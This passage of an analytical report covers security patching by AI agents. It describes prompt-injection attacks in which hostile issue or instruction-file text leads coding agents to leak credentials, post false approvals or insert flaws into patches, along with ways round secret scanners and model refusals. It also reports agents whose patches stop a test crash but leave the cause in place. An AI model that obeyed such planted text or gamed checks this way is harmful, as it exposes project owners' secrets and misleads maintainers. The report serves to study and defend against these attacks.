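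The tests also show that the software around the model affects whether an attack works. The team compared its results on 69 possible attack paths with the predictions of three older benchmarks, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them. Fourteen paths worked in real workflows. The best benchmark, AgentDojo, missed ten of those and wrongly predicted success for eight that failed. The other two missed all fourteen. A vendor that relied on such simulations could therefore miss real attacks and spend time on harmless ones.

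### Flaws in the vendors' own tools

Microsoft found a security gap in the Claude Code action, the component that runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows. Anthropic had foreseen that hostile text might lead the agent to run commands, so commands could run in a sandbox stripped of credentials. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. Microsoft's researchers used hostile text to make the agent read the customer's Anthropic key in a test workflow that people without write access could trigger. They also bypassed the model's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys.

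The key would let a thief use Anthropic's models at the customer's expense. It would not by itself let the thief change code, though other credentials in the same workflow might. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May that stops the tool from reading certain system files. Anthropic could correct this flaw, much as vendors correct memory errors in antivirus engines, even though attackers could still manipulate the model.

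In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three vendors' agents. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged had stolen pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that those repositories used the default configurations and that one issue from a stranger was enough to carry out the attack. If the companies that make the agents did not configure them safely, ordinary projects are unlikely to.

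The consequences differed between products. SC Media reports that hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code in the pipeline, which might expose tokens and let the attacker modify the repository. Google's Gemini CLI had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

Novee also found that Claude Code could leak data through its requests to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The attacker could read the data from public download counts, so the agent did not have to post anything. Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, credits Novee and says that users with automatic updates had already received the fix. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), listed no known exploitation as of 23 June.

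*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes the flaw with the widest potential reach, which could have let an attacker compromise any repository using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to the Claude Code action, roughly three times the number that had referred to Trivy's. An attacker who changed the action itself might have reached many of those workflows at once, as the attackers did when they redirected Trivy's tags.

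Commercial security agents may have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* examines the access these agents need and argues that an agent which decides for itself what is safe to run gives attackers a new target, because they can persuade the agent instead of a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* connects this argument with Daybreak and Patch the Planet. The concern fits Daybreak's automatic review mode better than Patch the Planet, where people check each patch, although the agent may have run hostile code before that check.

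### Bug reports that lead to flawed patches

The attacks described so far mostly made an agent reveal or overlook something. Two studies tested whether a bug report could make a repair agent write a flaw into the program while fixing the reported bug. In both, the attacker could only submit a report and had no access to the repository or the model.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, started from 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set for repair agents. They rewrote each bug report so that it still described the bug but also led the agent to add a flaw that the project's tests would not trigger. They could revise a report up to ten times after seeing the agent's patch. They tested twelve combinations of three agents and five models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

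Of the patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, between 71% and 91% contained the flaw. These percentages exclude the many reports for which the agent produced no working fix. The 91% came from an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash that fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of all reports led to a working but flawed patch. The highest share of all reports, about 39%, came from an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 that fixed 45% of the bugs and added the flaw to 87% of those fixes. Better repair agents can be more useful to an attacker because a project is more likely to accept a patch that works.

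Some of the flaws may have been hard to exploit. Chen and colleagues tried to trigger them with inputs written by hand and succeeded for between 10% and 73% of the working patches, depending on the agent and model. They regard these rates as a lower bound, since other inputs might have worked.

A year later, *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple agent with three newer models, GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. The test used 750 misleading reports, five for each of 150 bugs. Each of the five was written to introduce a different kind of flaw, such as weak protection of sensitive data or a way to exhaust the program's resources. Between 48.5% and 54.0% of the reports led to a patch that passed the tests and contained the flaw.

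They also reconstructed reports in the style of the earlier study for four of the five kinds of flaw and tried them on the same three models. Only 18.8% to 26.4% succeeded. The newer models may resist the older attack better, but Chen and colleagues had tuned their reports to the agent under attack, and an attacker who did this again might succeed more often than in the rerun.

The newer benchmark also gave the attacker some help. Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used each bug's known correct fix to decide where the flaw should go. An attacker reporting an unfixed bug would not have that fix. The flaws also take their hostile input from the settings of the program's runtime environment. On many servers, outsiders can't change those settings, so a patch could contain the flaw without letting them exploit it.

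The largest assumption is that no one carefully reviews a patch after it passes the tests. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically or has a careless reviewer, and Trad's team counts an attack as successful once the patch passes the tests. Neither condition matches how Codex Security or CodeMender is normally used, but some projects do merge automatically, and UpGuard found many agent configuration files that allowed unreviewed changes.

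A careful maintainer might catch many of these patches. In one example, a report about a mathematical error in the astronomy library Astropy led the agent to fix the error and also add a function that could run external commands. A reviewer might well question why a mathematical routine needs such a function. But both studies used software to detect the patches, so their figures don't measure how often people would notice them.

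Code scanners and language models both did poorly at detecting the malicious patches. In tests by Trad and colleagues, the scanner Semgrep flagged between 31.6% and 39.6% of the successful patches, and another scanner, Bandit, flagged between 10.4% and 13.2%. The researchers then gave language models the report, the patch and the scanner's findings and asked whether the repair was malicious. The models were right 65.9% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 75.8% of the time. Their most common mistake was classifying the harmful addition as an ordinary repair or feature. A project that replaced its human reviewer with a second model would still accept some of these patches, and might also reject sound ones.

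### Refusals and successes outside the laboratory

The campaign in which attackers first stole Trivy's token also included two failed attempts to instruct a reviewing model. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes two pull requests that the hackerbot-claw account opened on the open source project ambient-code in February 2026. The first replaced the project's instruction file with directions to alter a document, save the change and post a false approval. The second disguised similar directions as ordinary review guidelines.

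The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and posted a public warning about the attempt. Its second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. The refusals are good evidence of resistance because the project had configured the workflow badly. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, the workflow had write access, and it loaded the stranger's version of the instruction file. CyberScoop quotes Aikido researcher Daelman as saying that if an attacker can trigger a workflow with one such Claude setting, it is "almost always possible to leak" a privileged token.

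The project also limited the agent to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. If the model had obeyed, it could not have changed the document through its permitted tools, but it could still have posted the false approval. The model's refusal was the only barrier against that which Sharma describes.

GitInject's results suggest that resistance is improving, though unevenly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 withstood every attack in the table. Both instruction-file attacks succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but also against the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each attack was run only five times, so zero successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. The attempts on ambient-code were also fairly conspicuous because they called for vandalism, whereas the GitInject attack that narrowed the scope of a review only required the model to leave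 something out.

Other attempts got further. Before studying Anthropic's action, Microsoft had seen hostile text in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one case, the attacker targeted a copy of a large documentation project by filing an issue that looked like a feature request. The project's agent could search and read files and open pull requests without supervision. It added hidden code to a page and proposed the change. If someone had merged and published it, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on the copy before trying it elsewhere.

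This closely resembles the repair studies, and a stranger with no write access got an agent to prepare a malicious change. However, this happened on a copy, and Microsoft reports no merge.

In the same month as the attempts on ambient-code, an attack on Cline did reach users. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, attackers compromised a workflow that used the Claude Code action, stole an npm publishing token, and released a malicious version of Cline containing an unauthorised agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Trivy's users suffered a similar attack the following month. RyotaK warned in June that attackers had already exploited variants of the mistakes described in *Poisoning Claude Code*.

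Laboratory results show that these attacks are possible under specified conditions, and the Cline case shows that at least one such chain works in practice. Neither shows how often attacks succeed. The 71% to 91% in the first repair study leaves out failed repairs and human review, so it is not the chance that a real project will accept a flawed patch. The count of 30,300 workflow files doesn't show how many let strangers start an agent or how many hold a credential worth stealing.

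Even a small success rate could matter to an attacker who automates the search for targets, as hackerbot-claw did. Suppose 300 projects use an unsafe configuration and their models refuse 95% of attempts. An attacker who tried each project once would compromise about 15 of them. Public warnings like Claude's might alert the other projects, but only if someone read the warnings in time.

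## How often AI-written security patches are wrong

A patching agent can leave a flaw open, or add a new one, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In studies published in 2026, the share of successful patches ranges from 26% to more than 97%, mostly because the researchers defined success differently and chose different flaws.

### A crash stopped in the wrong place

mruby, a lightweight version of the programming language Ruby, runs a program in two steps. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. If a function call has 14 or fewer arguments (the values it passes to the function), the compiler hands them over separately. If it has 15 or more, the compiler should pack them into a single array, which the virtual machine then unpacks.

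*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a flaw in this packing, CVE-2022-1276, to show how a patch can pass its test and still be wrong. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the 15, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one of its checks used 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, the virtual machine received 15 separate values, treated them as packed, and used a plain value as the address of an array. It then read memory it should not have touched and crashed.

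The crash report lists functions in the virtual machine and contains nothing that points to the compiler. mruby's developers corrected the check in the compiler, while the AI agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. The proof of concept no longer crashed mruby, so the patch would have passed a test that used only this input.

The compiler still made the same mistake. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had guarded only one, so a similar assignment could still cause the bad read in another. If the first value was a real array, it passed the new check. mruby then treated the array's contents as the whole list of arguments and computed a wrong answer without reporting an error.

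Shen and colleagues found that agents often patch this way. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 300 known flaws from an older test set called SEC-bench, and it stopped the supplied crash in 97.3% of them. In 81% of cases, its patch changed a function named in the crash report. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the functions named in the report, but for 64% of those 92, the agent still patched a named function and passed the test.

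### Stricter checks in PatchBench

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose real fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent has to trace the crash back to its cause.

The PatchBench researchers also tried to stop agents from reciting fixes that their models had seen in training. They measured recitation on SEC-bench by scoring each patch for its similarity to the developers' own. Overlap between the changed lines made up 60% of the score, and the structure of the surrounding code made up the other 40%. On average, 25% of the agents' patches scored above 0.75, the threshold for a memorised fix, compared with 11% when the models worked without an agent's tools. Some flaws have only one obvious repair, so a close match does not prove memorisation. For PatchBench, the researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version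 of its program and rewrote the code around it, and the share of close matches fell almost to zero.

Each agent received the code, one proof of concept and the crash report. To check its patch, the researchers generated variants of the proof of concept and ran all of them. They also compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and then ran the project's own tests.

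| Agent and model | Stops the supplied crash | Stops all variants | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

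There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved. Of the 81 patches by Codex that stopped the supplied crash but failed a later check, 41 were local guards like the one in mruby. Some patches by other agents damaged the program. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup, an agent built by Trail of Bits, stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

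The success rate for an average flaw is probably higher than 59%, because the researchers excluded flaws whose fix lay where the crash report pointed, and those are easier to repair. The agents also had a limit of $5 per task and worked at medium reasoning effort, but raising the limit to $25 lifted Codex's score only to 61.5%. The 59% may slightly overstate success on the flaws tested, since a manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause in place.

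The makers of Codex Security and CodeMender say their agents test patches before a person sees them. The agents try to reproduce a flaw and then check the fix, which is useful but may show little more than the first column of the table does. For a newly found flaw, there is no correctly repaired version to compare the patch with. An operator can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, but then cannot easily tell a mistake from a change that the right fix requires.

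### What the maintainers wanted

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) wanted to measure correctness without relying on their own judgement. When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test of how the program should now behave. The Northwestern University team collected 112 such cases from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and ran each maintainer's test on the agents' patches.

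In one case, PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, could crash when a program gave it a number and an empty list. The maintainers' fix stopped the crash and still let programs combine a number with a digit stored as text, which PHP is meant to allow. A more defensive patch would also stop the crash, but it would reject that harmless combination with an error, which could break websites that worked before. Both patches pass PHP's older tests, but only the maintainers' version passes the new one.

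| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the project's older tests | Passes the maintainers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About one in three Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new test. The older tests, which a project would normally run before merging a patch, caught very little. Some of the failed patches may have been acceptable, because a maintainer's test can require one design when several would be safe. The 60.7% is therefore better read as the share of patches that did what the maintainers intended than as the share that were secure.

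Le and colleagues also show that a benchmark can easily score agents too high or too low. One agent with web access looked up the maintainers' fix and followed it, and another found a similar earlier fix in the repository's history. The team blocked both routes in its main experiments. An agent also failed despite writing a correct patch, because it had edited the same test file as the maintainers, which stopped the new test from loading. Without safeguards, such conflicts could affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore reflect the test setup.

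### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published much lower figures in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. The paper covers six serious flaws that became public between late March and mid-May, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each fix required substantial changes in several files, functions or code paths.

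The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each flaw, using nine versions of the instructions and three ways of working, which ranged from a single attempt to free exploration. Each model ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 runs in which the model seemed to have looked for the real fix.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance. Another 20.1% fixed it but altered the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

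Even the successful patches were often fragile. Spring AI passed users' text to a component that could run it as code, and the safe repair was to replace that component with a restricted one. Both models often left the original in place and tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the text first, so an attacker who wrote the same input differently might still get through. 1Password puts the share of robust fixes at 17%.

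Trail of Bits responded on 15 September with a post titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary, its main objections were that some of the instructions told the agents to apply the wrong fix, that some forbade them to test their work, and that the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, had blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but it called this figure an upper bound and far too generous as a measure of complete repair.

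The objection about wrong instructions is fair, but by 1Password's figures they explain only a small part of the low score. The share of clean patches rose from 26% to 31% when the agents received only correct guidance, and fell to 15% when they received wrong guidance. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post on the flyingpenguin blog, quotes the original paper's figure for correct guidance as 65.0%, apparently on a looser measure of success. Wrong instructions may therefore matter more than 1Password's summary suggests.

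Patching agents may also have to work from wrong guidance, because people who report bugs often misjudge the cause. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that 24.7% of patches were clean when the instructions suggested no fix, compared with 7.4% when they suggested a plausible but wrong one. Some agents followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tools had found evidence against it.

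Because the study forbade tests, it is less relevant to products such as CodeMender, which routinely run code. The Northwestern experiments suggest how much this might matter. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%, so testing helped the agent mostly with the input it already had. Nobody in the dispute has published results for the same six flaws at the highest reasoning setting, so the effect of the choice of setting is unknown.

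Trail of Bits' 86% and 1Password's 26% can both be roughly right, because blocking one exploit is much easier than repairing the flaw cleanly. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of gap with different flaws and checks.

### Errors in the grading

The way 1Password graded the patches is a more serious problem. The two models being tested graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the results. As flyingpenguin points out, the paper itself reports that these grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time.

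The graders also had a faulty answer key for the Linux flaw, known as Copy Fail. It treated the kernel maintainers' first fix as correct, but that fix contained a boundary calculation error that the maintainers repaired in the next change. Of the 783 patches for this flaw, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24. The two models made the error at almost the same rate (32% for ChatGPT and 31% for Claude), which matters for faults that spread across many codebases.

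flyingpenguin treats these errors as proof that the study is disinformation. But both of the grading errors that the post examines in detail made the models look better than they were. The reported rate of new flaws, 4.5%, corresponds to about 274 patches. Adding the 224 that the graders missed gives about 498, or 8.2%. For the Chrome flaw, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the problem to another part of the code, and the graders accepted many of them as clean. The graders may have been too harsh elsewhere, so nobody can say what the corrected total would be. The researchers also described both problems in their paper, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to deceive, although readers of the summary would not have learned of them.

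1Password published updates to the paper on 26 October. The new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", while the old one referred to vulnerability patches in general. The company now says its choice of constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. The main figures did not change, and ITmedia's article of 2 December, which cites the revised edition, still gives 26.0% and 20.1%. Hoodlet, one of the original authors, took no part in the updates.

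Both sides have something to gain. 1Password used the study to launch a research unit, and its research page shows the figures beside links to product demonstrations without mentioning that the six flaws were unusually complex. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the study criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that all three authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain faults the study for overlooking earlier research and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. PatchBench is a better basis for a general estimate because its team checked patches by running code and reviewed every reference fix by hand. The team also received gifts from OpenAI, but its results are not flattering to OpenAI's models.

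### Newer models

Agents are improving quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares results on 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which the team competed. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of them (52%). By early 2026, the best agents repaired about 45 (71%).

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a set of 250 tasks published on 10 November, tests the most recent models. The agent has to both find and repair flaws that the researchers planted in a real codebase. It gets a description of what an attacker might try, but no crash report and no hint of how many flaws there are. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the program still works.

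Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% of the CWE-bench tasks on an average attempt. Three other models scored within three points of it: GPT-6 Astra solved 64.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 65.0% and Muse Wonder 66.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with PatchBench's 59%, because CWE-bench covers eight languages and many kinds of flaw that involve no crash. Its tasks are also harder in one respect, since the agent must look for the problem. An attempt counts as a failure if the model's safety filter refuses the task, although a refusal does a codebase less harm than a bad patch.

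Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but an operator would need a reliable way to pick out the good patch to benefit from the extra attempts. The leading models also failed on different tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. Cheap models have come close to the leaders. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% at about four cents an attempt, so a project can afford to generate far more patches than its maintainers can read.

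### The missing human baseline

People write faulty patches too, and an agent that gets 60% of patches right could still do better than an overworked maintainer. None of these studies measured how often human developers fail on the same tasks.

The benchmarks are poorly suited to such a comparison because they use human fixes as the standard. Le and colleagues included a case only if the maintainers' patch passed every check. Shen and colleagues found that developers' security fixes do not always remove the cause of a flaw, so they discarded the cases where the cause remained and cleaned up many of the other fixes. Both teams had good reasons, but they removed human mistakes before testing the agents.

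flyingpenguin offers two examples of human error from the 1Password paper. One is the kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail. The other is from freenginx, a web server whose maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, which let a client crash the server. Two cases that drew attention because they went wrong cannot give a rate. A fair test would give experienced developers the same flaws, information and time limits, and then check their patches in the same way.

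No study has measured how often patching agents make errors across the ordinary mixture of easy and difficult flaws they meet. The 0.53% of fixes that OpenAI rolled back on its own systems doesn't measure this either, because those fixes had already passed the company's checks and probably included many simple repairs. Wheeler notes that many flaws need a change to only one line or a few adjacent ones, and that AI can be especially good at fixing these once someone has identified the problem.

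### How many new flaws would reach users

Suppose that agents write 10,000 patches, that 4.5% of them add a flaw, and that human reviewers catch 80% of those. The agents add 450 flaws, the reviewers stop 360, and 90 reach users. In general, the number is

patches × share that add a flaw × (1 − share that reviewers catch).

The 4.5% comes from 1Password's six complex flaws and is probably too high for routine repairs. But PatchBench offers some support for a figure of that size. On average, about 4% of patches failed its check for new memory errors on harmless inputs, and that check cannot detect other kinds of flaw. The 80% is invented. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of review, and when the 4.5% is replaced by 8.2%, which includes the kernel errors that 1Password's graders missed.

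| Share of patches that add a flaw | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 225 | 90 | about 23 |
| 8.2% | 410 | 164 | 41 |

Review quality matters more than the difference between the two error rates, and it may fall as the number of patches grows. Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that to be sure of a patch for a complex flaw, a reviewer often needs to understand the code well enough to have written the fix. They spent $2 to $3 generating and testing each patch, so an agent can easily produce more patches than a small team has time to understand. In comments to 1Password, Anthropic, which sells one of the two models, recommended checking patches by running them and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers.

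At 1Password's rates, the agents would close far more old flaws than the 90 new ones they add. 26% of the patches would be clean, so even if reviewers accepted only those and the 90 flawed ones they missed, the projects would close 2,600 flaws. That is a large net gain if old and new flaws are equally dangerous. The gain would be smaller if the 90 included the same error in many codebases, or if attackers had used hostile bug reports to steer some of the patches.

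Incomplete patches are a bigger problem in this example. In 1Password's study, 51.5% of patches failed to close the original flaw, which would be 5,150 out of 10,000. If reviewers caught 80% of these as well, 1,030 flaws would remain open, and maintainers would have stopped looking for them because they believed the code was repaired. In an open source project, the merged patch would also show attackers where to look for the flaw.

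## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and faults shared by many systems

The estimate of 90 new flaws treats each bad patch as a separate mistake, but systems that rely on the same component can also fail together. On 19 July 2024, a single faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines without any attacker being involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

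### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon product uses a program called a sensor on each machine to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code, and between versions it sends out Rapid Response Content, data files with rules about what behaviour to look for.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

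One of the two rules that CrowdStrike released on 19 July had a real pattern in that field. To check it, the sensor tried to read a 21st memory address from a list that held only 20, one for each value. It read past the end of the list and used the unrelated number that was there as an address, which was invalid, so the sensor crashed. This part of the sensor ran in the Windows kernel, so the whole machine crashed too, whereas the same fault in an ordinary program would usually have crashed only that program.

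Several checks could have revealed the mismatch earlier.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| 12 automated test cases | All used a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value |
| Four releases in March and April | None of the rules used the 21st field |
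| Content Validator on 19 July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The Content Validator, the program that checks new rules before release, compared them with the same definitions file that CrowdStrike's engineers used to write them. The rule was valid by that definition, so the validator could not detect that the sensor's code did not match the definition.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on the March stress test, the validator and its earlier successful releases when it sent out the new rules. Those successes were poor evidence about a field that none of them had used. Microsoft's certification programme did not cover the new rules either. It covers each new sensor version, tested with the content files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote the file containing these rules months after releasing the sensor version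 that introduced the fault.

### Withdrawal and recovery

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The company already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file was Rapid Response Content, which was not released in stages and which customers could not delay. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

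Delaying this update by a few hours to release it in stages would probably have harmed customers very little, because its purpose was to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The usual argument for skipping stages, that customers need protection from new attacks quickly, therefore seems weak here.

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so an affected machine could crash again before downloading a correction. Administrators had to restart machines in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that many companies encrypt their disks with Microsoft's BitLocker, and that some could not get the recovery keys they needed because of the outage itself. Microsoft released a tool that automated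 the manual steps, but according to Microsoft's *KB5042429*, it still required boot media, such as a USB drive.

By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level in the week before the update. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

A similar failure had occurred in April 2010, when a McAfee antivirus update wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as malware on machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and many machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the fault was in a data update, and administrators often had to repair machines one by one.

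### Changes since the outage

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now releases content to successively larger groups of machines, called rings, and checks for problems before moving to the next ring. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can set separate schedules for test machines, ordinary workstations and critical systems, or pin a content version. Customers who pin old content do not receive new detection rules, a drawback that pinning also had for Trivy's users. The sensor can also detect when a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode.

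SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates gradually through deployment rings. Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which lets Windows 11 machines download a repair when they cannot start. It stays off on the Pro and Enterprise editions until an administrator enables it. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) expects that BitLocker will probably still require staff to handle PCs individually.

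The slowest change has been moving security products out of the kernel. *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (Microsoft, 2024) describes a September 2024 summit where Microsoft discussed the move with vendors. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) announced that a platform for doing this would enter private preview in July 2025. The finished platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It lets security products monitor files, processes and the Windows registry, and block harmful activity, without running their own code in the kernel.

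Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight vendors that plan to use the platform, including Microsoft. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike expects to update Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already have. In 2025 it argued that security software still needs kernel access because attackers exploit legitimate drivers that run there. More than two years after the outage, a fault in Falcon's kernel code could still crash a machine. Staged release has so far reduced the risk of another mass outage more than the move has, because it limits how many machines receive a faulty file, whether or not the code runs in the kernel.

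### What corresponds to a content update in a patching agent

An operator can change a patching agent's behaviour without changing the software around it, by replacing the model, editing the standing instructions or altering what the agent remembers from earlier tasks. If the operator hosts the agent, any of these changes can affect every customer's next scan. For example, a new model might tend to add a check at the point where a program crashes, while the old one more often looked for the cause. The agent would then write incomplete patches more often in every codebase it serves, even though no customer had changed a setting. This risk follows from how hosted agents work, not from a recorded incident.

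CrowdStrike stressed that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, and it helps explain why a file that could crash the kernel reached customers with fewer precautions than a new sensor version. An operator of a patching agent might make the same distinction, testing a new model thoroughly but treating a revised instruction or saved lesson as a minor change. Google's shared memory, which loads successful methods into later agents, would need the same care as a model update.

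Like CrowdStrike, OpenAI relied on past success when it removed manual steps from its internal patching as results improved. This is reasonable if future flaws resemble past ones, but a thousand good repairs of simple memory errors are little evidence of how the agent will handle a flaw in a login system.

An agent can also repeat a mistake without any update. If its model is wrong about how a popular library checks passwords, it may write the same weakness into many programs that use the library. Using agents from several companies would reduce this risk only to the extent that their models make different mistakes.

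### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

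More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm regression, two models of average accuracy would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points there, but about seven in the Hugging Face data, where a shared base architecture added another eight.

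Models sold under different brand names may also be closely related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

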